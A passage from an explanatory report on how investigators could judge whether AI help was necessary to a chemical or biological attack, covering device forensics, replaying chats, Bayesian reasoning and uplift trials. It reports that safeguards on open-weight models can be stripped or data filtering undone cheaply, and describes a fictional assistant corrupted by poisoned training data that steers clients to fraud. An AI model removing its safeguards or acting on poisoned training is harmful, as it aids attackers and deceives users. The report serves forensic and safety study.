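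Murtuza installed each program on simulated Windows and Linux computers, making six test set-ups, and compared a copy of the disk from before the installation with a later one to find the files the program had added. Murtuza then entered ten prompts containing unusual keywords, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk for the conversation. Murtuza also copied the computer's memory during the sessions, because memory can contain text that a program never writes to disk. That text disappears when the computer shuts down, so police who find a suspect's machine running may have only one chance to copy it.

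LM Studio left the fullest record. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all ten answers on both operating systems, with timestamps and the model's name and settings. LM Studio can also keep text from documents the user showed the model. With Ollama, Murtuza recovered every prompt typed at the command line but none of the answers. Other files identified exactly which models the user had downloaded. In the least favourable test, the disk contained none of the prompts, and the main evidence was the presence of a model.

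A full conversation on the man's laptop would be as useful as a provider log. If investigators recovered only his prompts, they would know that he was stuck and what he asked, but not whether the model found his mistake. They would have the model file, so they could ask the same model the same question. They would need to ask it many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the model gave the correct diagnosis in 95 of 100 attempts, the man very probably received it too, provided that the investigators had reproduced his settings and the earlier part of the conversation. They might be unable to run this test on a hosted model if the company had retired the version he used.

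The mere presence of a model is much weaker evidence. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that models altered with one safeguard-removal tool had been downloaded 13 million times, according to the tool's creator. Very few of those downloads can have been for attacks. Even a model with its safeguards removed is therefore poor evidence that its owner meant to hurt anyone, and it does not show that he ever asked it about chemistry.

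Murtuza assumes that investigators have lawful access to the whole disk and memory, and that the suspect is neither a highly capable state actor nor a sophisticated individual using advanced concealment. The tests were also easier than most real cases. They used ten prompts and August 2025 software on clean machines that nobody used for anything else before the search. Police might get a laptop a year after the relevant conversation, or find that the suspect has replaced it. Evidence may therefore be absent even if the suspect used a model every day, and the complete recovery from LM Studio does not show how often police would recover such evidence.

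### Records held by other companies

The most capable open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the example of Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, which takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end AI chips. One recommended set-up uses 64 or more. Almost any individual who wanted to use the model would have to rent the hardware or pay a company that already runs it.

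A company that hosts an open-weight model can keep the same kinds of records as OpenAI or Anthropic, subject to its own retention rules. People often use open-weight models through such companies. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Investigators who learn that a suspect used an open-weight model should find out where it ran before they conclude that no log exists.

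A company that only rents out computers would normally know less. It could identify the paying customer and the hours of use, but it might have no copy of the prompts, because the customer controls the software. If the man rented a powerful machine for two evenings and produced his first successful batch the following week, those dates would give investigators a reason to ask what he used the machine for. If the rented disk still existed, it might contain the same kinds of files that Murtuza found on ordinary computers.

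Download sites may also hold evidence. LM Studio stores models in folders named after the publisher and the online collection they came from, so police can use a seized laptop to work out which site to ask. The site might have a record of the account name, internet address and date. Its records would not show what the person did with the model afterwards, and the download could have happened years before the attack. Sites can also take models down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but this does not remove the copies people already have.

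An attacker who ran models only on a home computer would usually have had weaker help. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla comparison in which the best open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 40 on a general test of ability, 23 points below the top score. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top. If investigators can establish what hardware the attacker had, they can rule out some of the models the attacker might have used.

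### How much could an open-weight model have helped?

An attacker could have had serious help from an AI system even if no provider has a log of it, because open-weight models are now only a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before a given date a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model at the time on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days. Several earlier open-weight flagships were two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills.

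None of these figures covers biology or chemistry, and the gap may differ between fields, for example because developers can deliberately weaken a model in one area. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that led Raschka's open-weight ranking. In August 2025, OpenAI made a direct comparison in biology, testing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge relevant to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. That result is old, but it suggests that open-weight models were not especially far behind in biology.

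The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent scores, comparing the AI company Reflection's open-weight model Beam with twelve others. On a test of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the thirteen models scored between 48.3% and 61%. A score of 31% would beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own specialism. On a multiple-choice test of chemistry relevant to weapons, the models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where guessing would give 25%. These scores are high, but the written tests don't measure how well a model can get a beginner through a practical task.

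Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 participants without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus on paper. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The low scores fit that conclusion, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. The score of 56 still matters because an investigation concerns one person, who may be just as unusual as that participant. The trial cannot show whether the score came from the model or from the participant's own ability.

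#### Whether the safeguards last

Many open-weight models answer dangerous questions without modification. In Reflection's tests, the most cautious model refused 77.1% of high-risk biological requests, but ten of the thirteen refused 35.9% or fewer. Users can also alter a downloaded model so that it refuses less. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that one of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 on a counter-terrorism safety test, while an altered version scored about 3.

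Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this on biological design tools in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but almost unchanged on others, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the missing data restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the safeguard as effective but not necessarily durable. Undoing it still takes suitable data and some expertise, which a novice may not have.

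Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it lacks. The developers of Apertus, a medium-sized open-weight model, tested versions without refusals (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). These versions wrote realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but none of the instructions were sufficient for making one at home or went beyond what is on the web. The test excluded biological weapons, and Apertus is much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Even if a model adds nothing to public information, a novice might need a chatbot to make use of it, as the man in the invented case did with his textbook.

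Investigators should test the copy they find on the suspect's device, not the developer's official release. The official release might refuse a question that the suspect's copy answered, or lack an ability that somebody had restored to it.

Safeguards on hosted models could also push attackers towards open-weight ones. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. If he is right, the best-known companies are least likely to have logs for the attacks in which AI matters most. Investigators who ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for records and get nothing would therefore learn little about whether the attacker had AI help.

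### How much does a missing record prove?

If investigators would probably have found a record of AI help had AI been necessary to the attack, finding none makes it less likely that AI was necessary. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less likely. In an invented example, investigators start with a 30% probability that AI was necessary. They search the suspect's devices and ask the relevant companies, but recover no record of AI help with the weapon. Such a search would find no record in 40% of cases where AI was necessary and 70% of cases where it was not.

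Out of 100 such attacks, AI would be necessary to 30, and 12 of those would leave no record. AI would be unnecessary to the other 70, of which 49 would leave no record. The probability that AI was necessary, given that investigators found nothing, is therefore

12 / (12 + 49) ≈ 20%.

Finding nothing in the search lowers the probability that AI played an important part from 30% to 20%, so it would be wrong to report that AI played no important part. The resulting probability depends on the quality of the search and the kind of attacker, as the other invented figures in this table show. Each row starts from 30%.

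| Situation | No record if AI was necessary | No record if AI was unnecessary | Probability that AI was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Intact devices covering the whole preparation | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Capable attacker who rarely leaves records | 90% | 95% | 29% |

If the attacker is capable, the missing record is almost worthless as evidence, because investigators would expect to find nothing whether or not AI was necessary. The probability that AI was necessary falls by only one percentage point. It could even rise, to 36%, if an empty search were 90% likely when AI was necessary and only 70% likely when it was not. This could happen if the attackers who needed AI were also better at hiding their activity, but investigators would need independent evidence of that. Otherwise, they could treat any lack of evidence as a sign of a clever suspect.

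The people who most need help with chemistry or biology may be no better than anyone else at hiding what they do on a computer. The starting probability should be well below 30% for an attacker with enough training to do the laboratory work alone. But a programmer who had never studied chemistry might both need AI and leave few traces of using it.

Investigators who find no evidence of AI use should therefore report what they searched. They may have read two years of complete files on every device the suspect owned, or found only one broken phone.

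### Text found on paper or in files

Suppose the police find no conversation but do find two printed pages that explain the man's mistake. They might hope to tell from the wording whether an AI model wrote the pages.

A watermark would be the best evidence. Like the DNA watermarks that design tools can add, a text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. For example, a system might use a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, and favour one half whenever several words would do. In ordinary text, about half the words would come from the favoured half. Assuming that each word is an independent choice, the probability that at least 140 of 200 words would come from that half by chance is less than one in ten million, but for at least 14 of 20 words it is about 6%. A watermark might therefore identify a long printed answer but not a short note.

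A clear watermark shows only that a system using that key produced the wording. It does not identify who asked the question, and the man could have printed an answer that somebody else obtained. A missing watermark proves little, because many models do not add one, and the pattern might not survive if the man wrote the advice down in his own words.

Without a watermark, investigators could try software that looks for typical features of AI writing, such as predictable wording or very regular sentences. This software can mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Laboratory instructions are particularly hard to classify because they tend to be formulaic whoever writes them. People who read a lot of chatbot answers may also start to write like them. A positive result might justify searching for an undiscovered device or account, but it would be a poor basis for telling a court that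 AI wrote the pages.

The police can do better if they have seized an open-weight model because, as Murtuza notes, the information in a model file can help to check whether a particular text could have come from that model. Investigators can also use the model to calculate how probable each successive word of the text is, then repeat the calculation with other models. If a long passage is far more probable under the seized model than under the others, that is evidence that the seized model wrote it. The comparison is less reliable if investigators do not know what question the man asked, and closely related models may give almost the same result.

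The content of the pages may be more informative than their style. As with chemical by-products, an unusual mistake would be a good clue to their source, especially if the seized model repeated it when investigators asked about the same step. If the pages match a textbook word for word, the man probably copied them, although a model trained on that book might have reproduced the text.

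## How can investigators tell whether a recorded answer made a difference?

If the police recover every message between the man in the invented case and Model A, they can read his description of the failing step and Model A's explanation of his mistake. But they still don't know whether the explanation changed anything, because someone who was about to solve the problem alone might have asked the same question.

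Finding the chats is weak evidence by itself, because many attackers who don't need AI will use it anyway. If every attacker who needed AI asked it about their plans, 80% of the others did too, and the police are equally likely to recover the chats in both groups, finding them multiplies the odds that AI was necessary by

1 / 0.80 = 1.25.

The factor is at most 1.25 on these assumptions, and it would be lower if some attackers who needed AI got its help through another person and had no chats of their own.

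The content of the chats, and how it fits the other evidence, can have a much larger effect on the probability that an answer made a difference. Investigators can check the chronology, compare the advice with what the attacker did, look for substitutes for the advice, examine the attacker's background and interview the attacker.

### Was the attacker stuck?

If an answer made a difference, the attacker should have been unable to do something before receiving it and able to do it afterwards. Dated notes, photographs and residues from failed batches can show both.

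The order of events can mislead because people often ask for help when things are going badly, and some of them would have succeeded soon anyway. Suppose the man failed seven times, asked Model A, and succeeded on his eighth attempt. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for such cases, puts the chance of success on the next attempt after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). For seven failures, that is 1/9, or 11%, so an immediate success without help would have been surprising. But by the same reasoning, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). If he had made twelve more attempts without help, his chance of succeeding at least once would have been 12/20, or 60%.

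The chronology is therefore stronger evidence that AI made the attack happen sooner than that the man would never have managed it without AI. The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely at the start, which tends to overstate a beginner's chances. It also assumes that he neither learned from his failures nor gave up.

Something else may also have happened at the same time as the answer, such as a delivery of better equipment or a call from a friend. Some attackers will have used a chatbot from the first day, so investigators will have no period of work without AI to compare against.

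### Did the attacker follow the advice?

An attacker can read an answer and ignore it. To show that he used it, investigators can compare the advice with what he did, as American prosecutors once did with a book.

In March 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired Perry, hoping to inherit a trust fund of nearly $2 million. More than a year before the murders, Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin, a mail-order publisher. Westword's *If Books Could Kill* reports that the prosecutor at his 1995 trial charted 22 similarities between the book's advice and the murders. The victims' families later sued Paladin, and the district judge's opinion in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (Williams, 1996) set passages from the manual beside Perry's acts, from his choice of weapon to his attempt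 to make the crime look like a burglary.

The comparison is strong evidence that Perry used the book, but the number of similarities means little on its own. *Murder By the Book*, from the civil rights organisation SPLC, counts more than two dozen, so the total depends partly on how one divides up the advice. Many killers would also do some of the same things without a manual. If, say, 60% of contract killers would hire a car anyway, Perry's doing so multiplies the odds that he was following the book by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An act that only 2% would think of independently could multiply them by as much as 50.

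Investigators should count departures from the advice as well as matches. Perry checked into a motel under his own name, which the manual warned against. That one lapse hardly suggests he hadn't read it, but a chart that lists only matches doesn't show how much of the manual's 130 pages he ignored.

Even a perfect match would show only that Perry used the book, and no court decided whether he needed it. For the purposes of its motion to end the case, Paladin conceded that it had assisted him and intended criminals to use the book, but argued that the First Amendment protected it. An appeals court rejected that defence in 1997 and, according to SPLC, held that the two concessions were enough to establish a claim of aiding and abetting. Showing that someone assisted a murder is a lower standard than showing that their help was necessary to it. A jury might have considered causation more closely,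 but Paladin settled in May 1999, days before the trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*. Hauprich, in *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*, thought causation would be the hardest part of a negligence claim, because Perry's own decision to kill came between the book and the deaths.

An AI company is unlikely to concede as much as Paladin did, so evidence that the man used the answer would matter more. As with chemical by-products, the best match is often an unusual mistake, such as a pointless precaution that Model A recommended and the man took. Investigators would still have to check whether the same mistake appears in his books, on websites he visited or in other chatbots' answers, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

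Investigators also need a record that connects the advice to the act. Police who face thousands of pages of chats may ask an AI system to find those connections, and it may guess. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had two language models examine the logs of AI agents that made simulated bank payments. In 28 cases, identifying the document an agent had cited required a table that the researchers had withheld. One model still named a document in 26 of those cases and was right in 22, but nothing in the evidence it had received supported those answers. A court would need to see the supporting record even if the guess was correct.

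### Could the attacker have got the same help elsewhere?

Perry was an ex-convict, and the police found several books on police investigations in his flat. He might have learned some of what he did from those books or from other criminals. For each piece of advice an attacker followed, investigators can ask whether it was also in another source the attacker had or could easily have found.

The other source has to be one the attacker would have been willing to use. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, did not try to get its bacteria from legitimate collections. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, presumes that the cult feared the bacteria could be traced. Asking an expert can carry a similar risk, because a chemist may wonder why a stranger wants to know. A chatbot may therefore have been necessary in practice to an attacker who could have reached an expert but didn't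 dare to ask.

Substitutes for Model A's answer look easier to find in hindsight than they were, because an investigator can search for the man's mistake by name and he couldn't. A fairer test is to have someone with similar schooling, who hasn't seen the answer, search using the man's description of the failure. To test whether Model B would have helped, investigators should give his exact words, including spelling mistakes, to the version that was available at the time.

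The attacker's search history can help, but the searches usually stop once the chatbot answers. Two hours of fruitless searching beforehand suggest that the explanation was hard for him to find, but he might still have found it in the following month without the chatbot.

### What could the attacker already do?

A person's training affects how likely they were to need help, but qualifications are only a rough guide to ability. Bleek writes that even the head of Aum's biological weapons programme, who had done doctoral work in virology, lacked practical knowledge of working with bacteria.

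Qualifications may be more informative for chemistry than for biology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, said that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can follow a chemical recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). On that view, a chemistry degree is a better reason than a biology degree to doubt that an attacker needed a chatbot. In either field, the best evidence is earlier success at a similar task, whether in a job, on a course or at home.

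Investigators also have to look for human helpers. If the man's cousin had called him the day before he asked Model A, the police would need to know what the two men discussed. A helper who realises what the advice was for has a strong reason to keep quiet, so an attacker who seems to have worked alone may have had help.

### What does the attacker say?

For *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, writes that nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

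The interviews changed the explanation of why the cult had spread a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax bacteria. Outsiders had put this down to a clerical error, a trial run or sabotage, but two members now said that people on the project had known the strain was harmless and planned to make it dangerous. Danzig and his colleagues suspected that a contact at the programme head's old university had supplied it. New analysis of samples that police had collected supported this by showing that the cult's bacteria closely matched a strain the university held. The theory remains speculative, but with the laboratory evidence it no longer rests only on one person's recollection.

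The interviews also suggested that the biological programme failed for several reasons. The cult probably never had dangerous bacteria. Bleek argues that if it had obtained them, it would have struggled to grow them, and its crude methods of spreading them would have harmed few outsiders. A chatbot that solved only the first problem would therefore probably not have led to a mass-casualty attack. When an attack succeeds, the attacker has overcome every obstacle, so AI was necessary if even one of them would have stopped him without it.

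An attacker may lie to understate or exaggerate an AI's help. Someone who is proud of his work may deny needing any. Someone facing a severe sentence may blame the chatbot, much as Ronald Howard claimed that a rap album had made him shoot a Texas police officer. Hauprich recounts that Howard hoped this claim would help him avoid the death penalty. The jury didn't believe him. In a later lawsuit, a court thought it more likely that he had fired to avoid arrest, because he was driving a stolen car.

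An honest attacker can also be wrong about whether the AI's answer helped him. Once he understands an explanation, it can seem obvious, and he may believe he was about to think of it himself. Investigators should therefore ask him what he thought the problem was before he read the answer, and compare his account with his notes from that week.

Investigators could also ask the chatbot why it answered as it did, but a model's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable. In their system, Sardianos and colleagues would treat an AI agent's explanation as one more item for investigators to explain, rather than as testimony.

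### Running the conversation again

In a replay, investigators send the attacker's prompts to the same model again. This can fill in answers missing from the log. Even when the log is complete, a replay can show whether the model usually gives the helpful answer or gave it by chance, and whether it would have refused if the attacker had stated his purpose. Investigators still have to infer how the attacker would have responded to a different answer.

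One obstacle is that a model chooses its words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at a temperature of 0.7, repeating a prompt almost always gave a new answer. Some variation remained at zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the number of different answers was about 24% of the number of runs.

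Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects that order. A tiny difference can change which of two words the model chooses, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. In one of the lab's tests, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*.

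Investigators who have an open-weight model can avoid much of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable answers, even with random word choice, if the user fixes the number that starts the random process. But investigators can repeat the attacker's run only if the attacker's software saved that number. Different hardware can also change the answers.

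Investigators can run the prompt many times and count how many answers contain the same diagnosis as the recorded one. The answers often don't need to match word for word, because the same diagnosis can be worded differently. If 60 of 100 answers contain it, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 69%. That range accounts only for chance, and would be misleading if the company had changed the model since the recorded answer.

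Companies sometimes change models without saying so. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on the same prediction tasks over 18 months and found that one undocumented update markedly changed a model's performance within a day. According to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), OpenAI says the "pinned" versions it offers to developers stay the same, but this helps investigators only if the attacker used a pinned version that the company still runs. If the company has retired that version, investigators can test a successor, but it may be more capable or more cautious.

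Account memory is another obstacle, because some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later ones. If Model A's memory included the man's equipment from an older chat, asking his question again without that memory might produce a vaguer answer. Leaving out the company's hidden instructions to the model or any web pages it looked up can have the same effect. Sardianos and colleagues propose that operators of AI agents save the model version, the random settings and every tool's responses so that investigators can later reproduce the conditions.

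### What different levels of access allow

Investigators' ability to explain the model's behaviour depends on what they can examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. White-box investigators have the model's weights and training data. Grey-box investigators have logs, prompts and settings but not the model itself. Black-box investigators can see only the model's inputs and outputs.

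Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a fictional financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has white-box access and can trace the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm has the logs and can rule out some other explanations, so it can reach a finding with medium confidence. An outside regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern but not its cause, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need a verifiable, timestamped record of which version and settings produced an answer. Without one, the regulator has to assume that the model it tested is the one that caused the harm. They present their scheme as a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

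These confidence levels apply to claims about why the AI behaved as it did. After an attack, the main question is what the attacker would have done without the AI's answer, and the model's weights provide almost no evidence of that. A complete log of the conversations and the attacker's dated notebook would be more useful. Police who seize a laptop with an open-weight model on it may have the weights but no record of what the attacker asked.

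### One log taken through the tests

Earlier sections assumed that Model A's answer got the man past the step he was failing at, but investigators would have to infer this. Suppose they arrest him after the attack and assemble these records.

| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Phone | Last message from his cousin |
| 9 March to 26 June | Notebook | Seven failed attempts at one step |
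| 28 June | Browser history | Two hours of searches about the failure |
| 29 June | Delivery record | Replacement for a worn piece of equipment |
| 30 June | Model A's log | His question, the correct diagnosis and a pointless precaution |
| 1 July | Notebook | The diagnosis in his own words, and the precaution |
| 3 July | Notebook | First success |
| 11 August | Police report | Attack |

The timing fits the theory that the answer helped, but it also fits the theory that the new equipment did, since that arrived a day earlier. Residue from two failed batches is fairly strong evidence for the answer, because it shows the mistake that Model A described and no sign of an equipment fault.

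The pointless precaution is the best match. It appears in none of his books or the websites he visited, and he wrote it down the day after Model A suggested it, so he almost certainly used the answer.

One of his textbooks explained the mistake, but in terms he didn't know and didn't use in his searches on 28 June. Investigators asked the June version of Model B his question 100 times, and 88 of the answers contained the correct diagnosis. He had a Model B account and could have asked it for free.

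He had no scientific training after school. His phone has no record of contact with his cousin after 2 March, and the cousin confirms there was none. Investigators find no other helper, although he could have met one without leaving a record.

In his interview, the man says he had already worked out the answer and only wanted confirmation. But in his notebook entry for 26 June, he blamed something else. He could have changed his mind in the next four days, but nothing he wrote or searched for suggests that he did.

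Model A's developer still runs the version named in the log, and 91 of 100 replays give the diagnosis, so the helpful answer was typical of the model. Investigators don't have the weights, but none of these conclusions requires them.

To estimate whether AI was necessary to the August attack, they should weigh this evidence together. If they multiplied the odds separately for each test, they would count some of it twice, because the chronology and the matching both rely on the notebook. Suppose they started at 30%, and judge that evidence like this would turn up in 40% of cases where AI was necessary and 5% of cases where it wasn't. The probability becomes

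(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 77%.

If the evidence would turn up in 15% of the cases where AI wasn't necessary, the result falls to 53%. Nobody has measured either percentage for real attackers, so investigators should report both results and explain their assumptions.

| Claim | Finding |
|---|---|
| He used Model A's answer | Almost certain |
| The answer got him past the step by 3 July | Very likely |
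| Without Model A, he would not have attacked in August | Unlikely, because Model B was available |
| Without any AI, he would not have attacked in August | More likely than not (53% to 77%) |
| Without any AI, he would never have attacked | Unresolved |

The last claim remains unresolved because the man had not set himself a deadline. He might have given up in July, or found the right page of his textbook in October.

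## What can experiments on AI assistance say about a single attack?

Investigators of the invented attack started from a 30% probability that AI was necessary, but nothing in the case supported that figure. Experiments might supply a better one. In a randomised trial of uplift, researchers randomly give some volunteers a chatbot and others only the internet, so the two groups should be about equally talented and persistent. If their success rates differ by more than luck can explain, the AI is the likely reason.

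Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers succeed with AI and 20 of another 100 succeed without it. The uplift for the group is 40 percentage points, but some of the 60 would probably have succeeded anyway, and the trial can't show which ones.

### From a group to one person

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that both occurred. For an attacker who used AI and succeeded, it is the probability that he would have failed without AI. A trial usually can't determine this probability, but it can limit the range of possible values. The table shows two populations of 100 people that would both produce the trial result above.

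| How a person would do | AI never hinders anyone | AI hinders some people |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without AI | 20 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with AI | 40 | 60 |
| Succeeds only without AI | 0 | 20 |
| Fails either way | 40 | 20 |

In both populations, 60 people succeed if everyone has AI and 20 succeed if nobody does. In the first, 40 of the 60 successes depended on AI, so the probability of necessity is 67%. In the second, all 60 depended on AI, so the probability is 100%. The second population also contains 20 people who would succeed without AI but fail with it, perhaps because it gives them bad advice. A trial that only counts successes can't reveal them.

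Let p₁ be the success rate with AI, p₀ the rate without it, and RR the risk ratio, p₁/p₀. Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity (PN) must lie between these bounds:

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

The lower bound comes from assuming that everyone who could succeed alone would also succeed with AI. That makes the number of successes that didn't need AI as large as possible, and the rest must have depended on it. The upper bound holds because the people who needed AI can't outnumber the people who would fail without it. In the example, the lower bound is 1 − 1/3 = 67%. The upper bound is capped at 100% because 0.8/0.6 is more than 1.

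The bounds assume that whether a person used AI was unrelated to how likely they were to succeed anyway. Random assignment ensures this within a trial, but an attacker chooses whether to use AI. To apply the bounds to him, investigators also have to assume that he resembles the trial's volunteers and that his task resembles theirs. The formula also treats the two success rates as exactly known, although a small trial measures them only roughly.

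If AI never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it, the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, 1 − 1/RR. Epidemiologists often use this formula for the probability of necessity without stating the assumption. The assumption is doubtful for chatbots because they often gave wrong advice in the laboratory trial with novices.

A trial also measures the effect of AI assistance against a particular baseline. If the control group had no AI, the result can't show whether an attacker needed Model A when Model B was available.

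### The doubling of risk

Courts faced the same problem in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals. A study may show that a chemical makes a disease more common, but each claimant has to show that the chemical probably caused their own illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as the criterion for legal responsibility.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people develop a disease, but among workers exposed to a solvent, 25 in every 1,000 do. The risk ratio is 2.5, and at least 15 of the 25 sick workers would have stayed well without the solvent. If the court knows nothing else about a sick worker, the probability of necessity is at least 60%, which satisfies the "more probable than not" standard. At a risk ratio of exactly 2, the lower bound is 50%.

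Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative. A risk ratio above 2 implies a probability above one half if the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise alike, but a lower ratio doesn't imply a probability below one half. If the solvent also protected some workers from the disease, it would have caused more of the cases than the ratio suggests.

The rule also treats everyone in the group alike. At a ratio of 2.5, all 25 sick workers could win, including up to ten who would have fallen ill anyway. If the ratio were 1.8, all 18 sick workers could lose, even though the solvent caused at least eight of their cases. Evidence about an individual worker can show whether the solvent caused that worker's illness, just as an attacker's notebook can show whether he was stuck.

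When investigators don't know whether the attacker used AI, they can use the correction for uncertain exposure in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), which multiplies the probability of causation by the probability of exposure given the outcome. Suppose half of the people who attempt a certain kind of attack use AI, and that AI makes success 2.5 times as likely without hindering anyone. AI users would then account for 2.5 of every 3.5 successful attacks, or 71%, and the probability of causation among them would be 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. The probability that a particular successful attack depended on AI would be 0.71 × 0.60, or about 43%, so AI would more likely than not have been unnecessary even though the risk ratio is above 2.

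### What the trials have found

The published tests of the newest models provide little evidence about necessity. Developers report such tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from the second half of 2026, Anthropic describes several exercises in which people worked with the model, but none included a comparison group that worked without it.

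In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. They may have been right, but the exercise didn't test this, because nobody attempted the task without AI.

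Anthropic also asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped with planning biological and chemical attacks. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, the score for information no better than textbooks or a simple web search. These ratings can guide decisions about safeguards, but they don't measure the two success rates in the formula.

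Anthropic cautiously treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, though it says it is hard to be fully confident of this. In its card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, urges Anthropic to scale up its tests with people.

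An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did have a trial with a control group. *Section 2*, a summary of its system card, reports that average scores on a virology task ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the best-scoring condition. Participants who used Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used an older model. The scores are evidence of substantial uplift in written planning. Dividing 0.68 by 0.27 wouldn't give a risk ratio, because the scores reflect partial credit, not the share of participants who produced a workable plan.

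#### Novices in a laboratory

The trial most relevant to practical skill is Active Site's, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site used mid-2025 models and recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in the Boston area. The volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

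The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute with fewer safeguards. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

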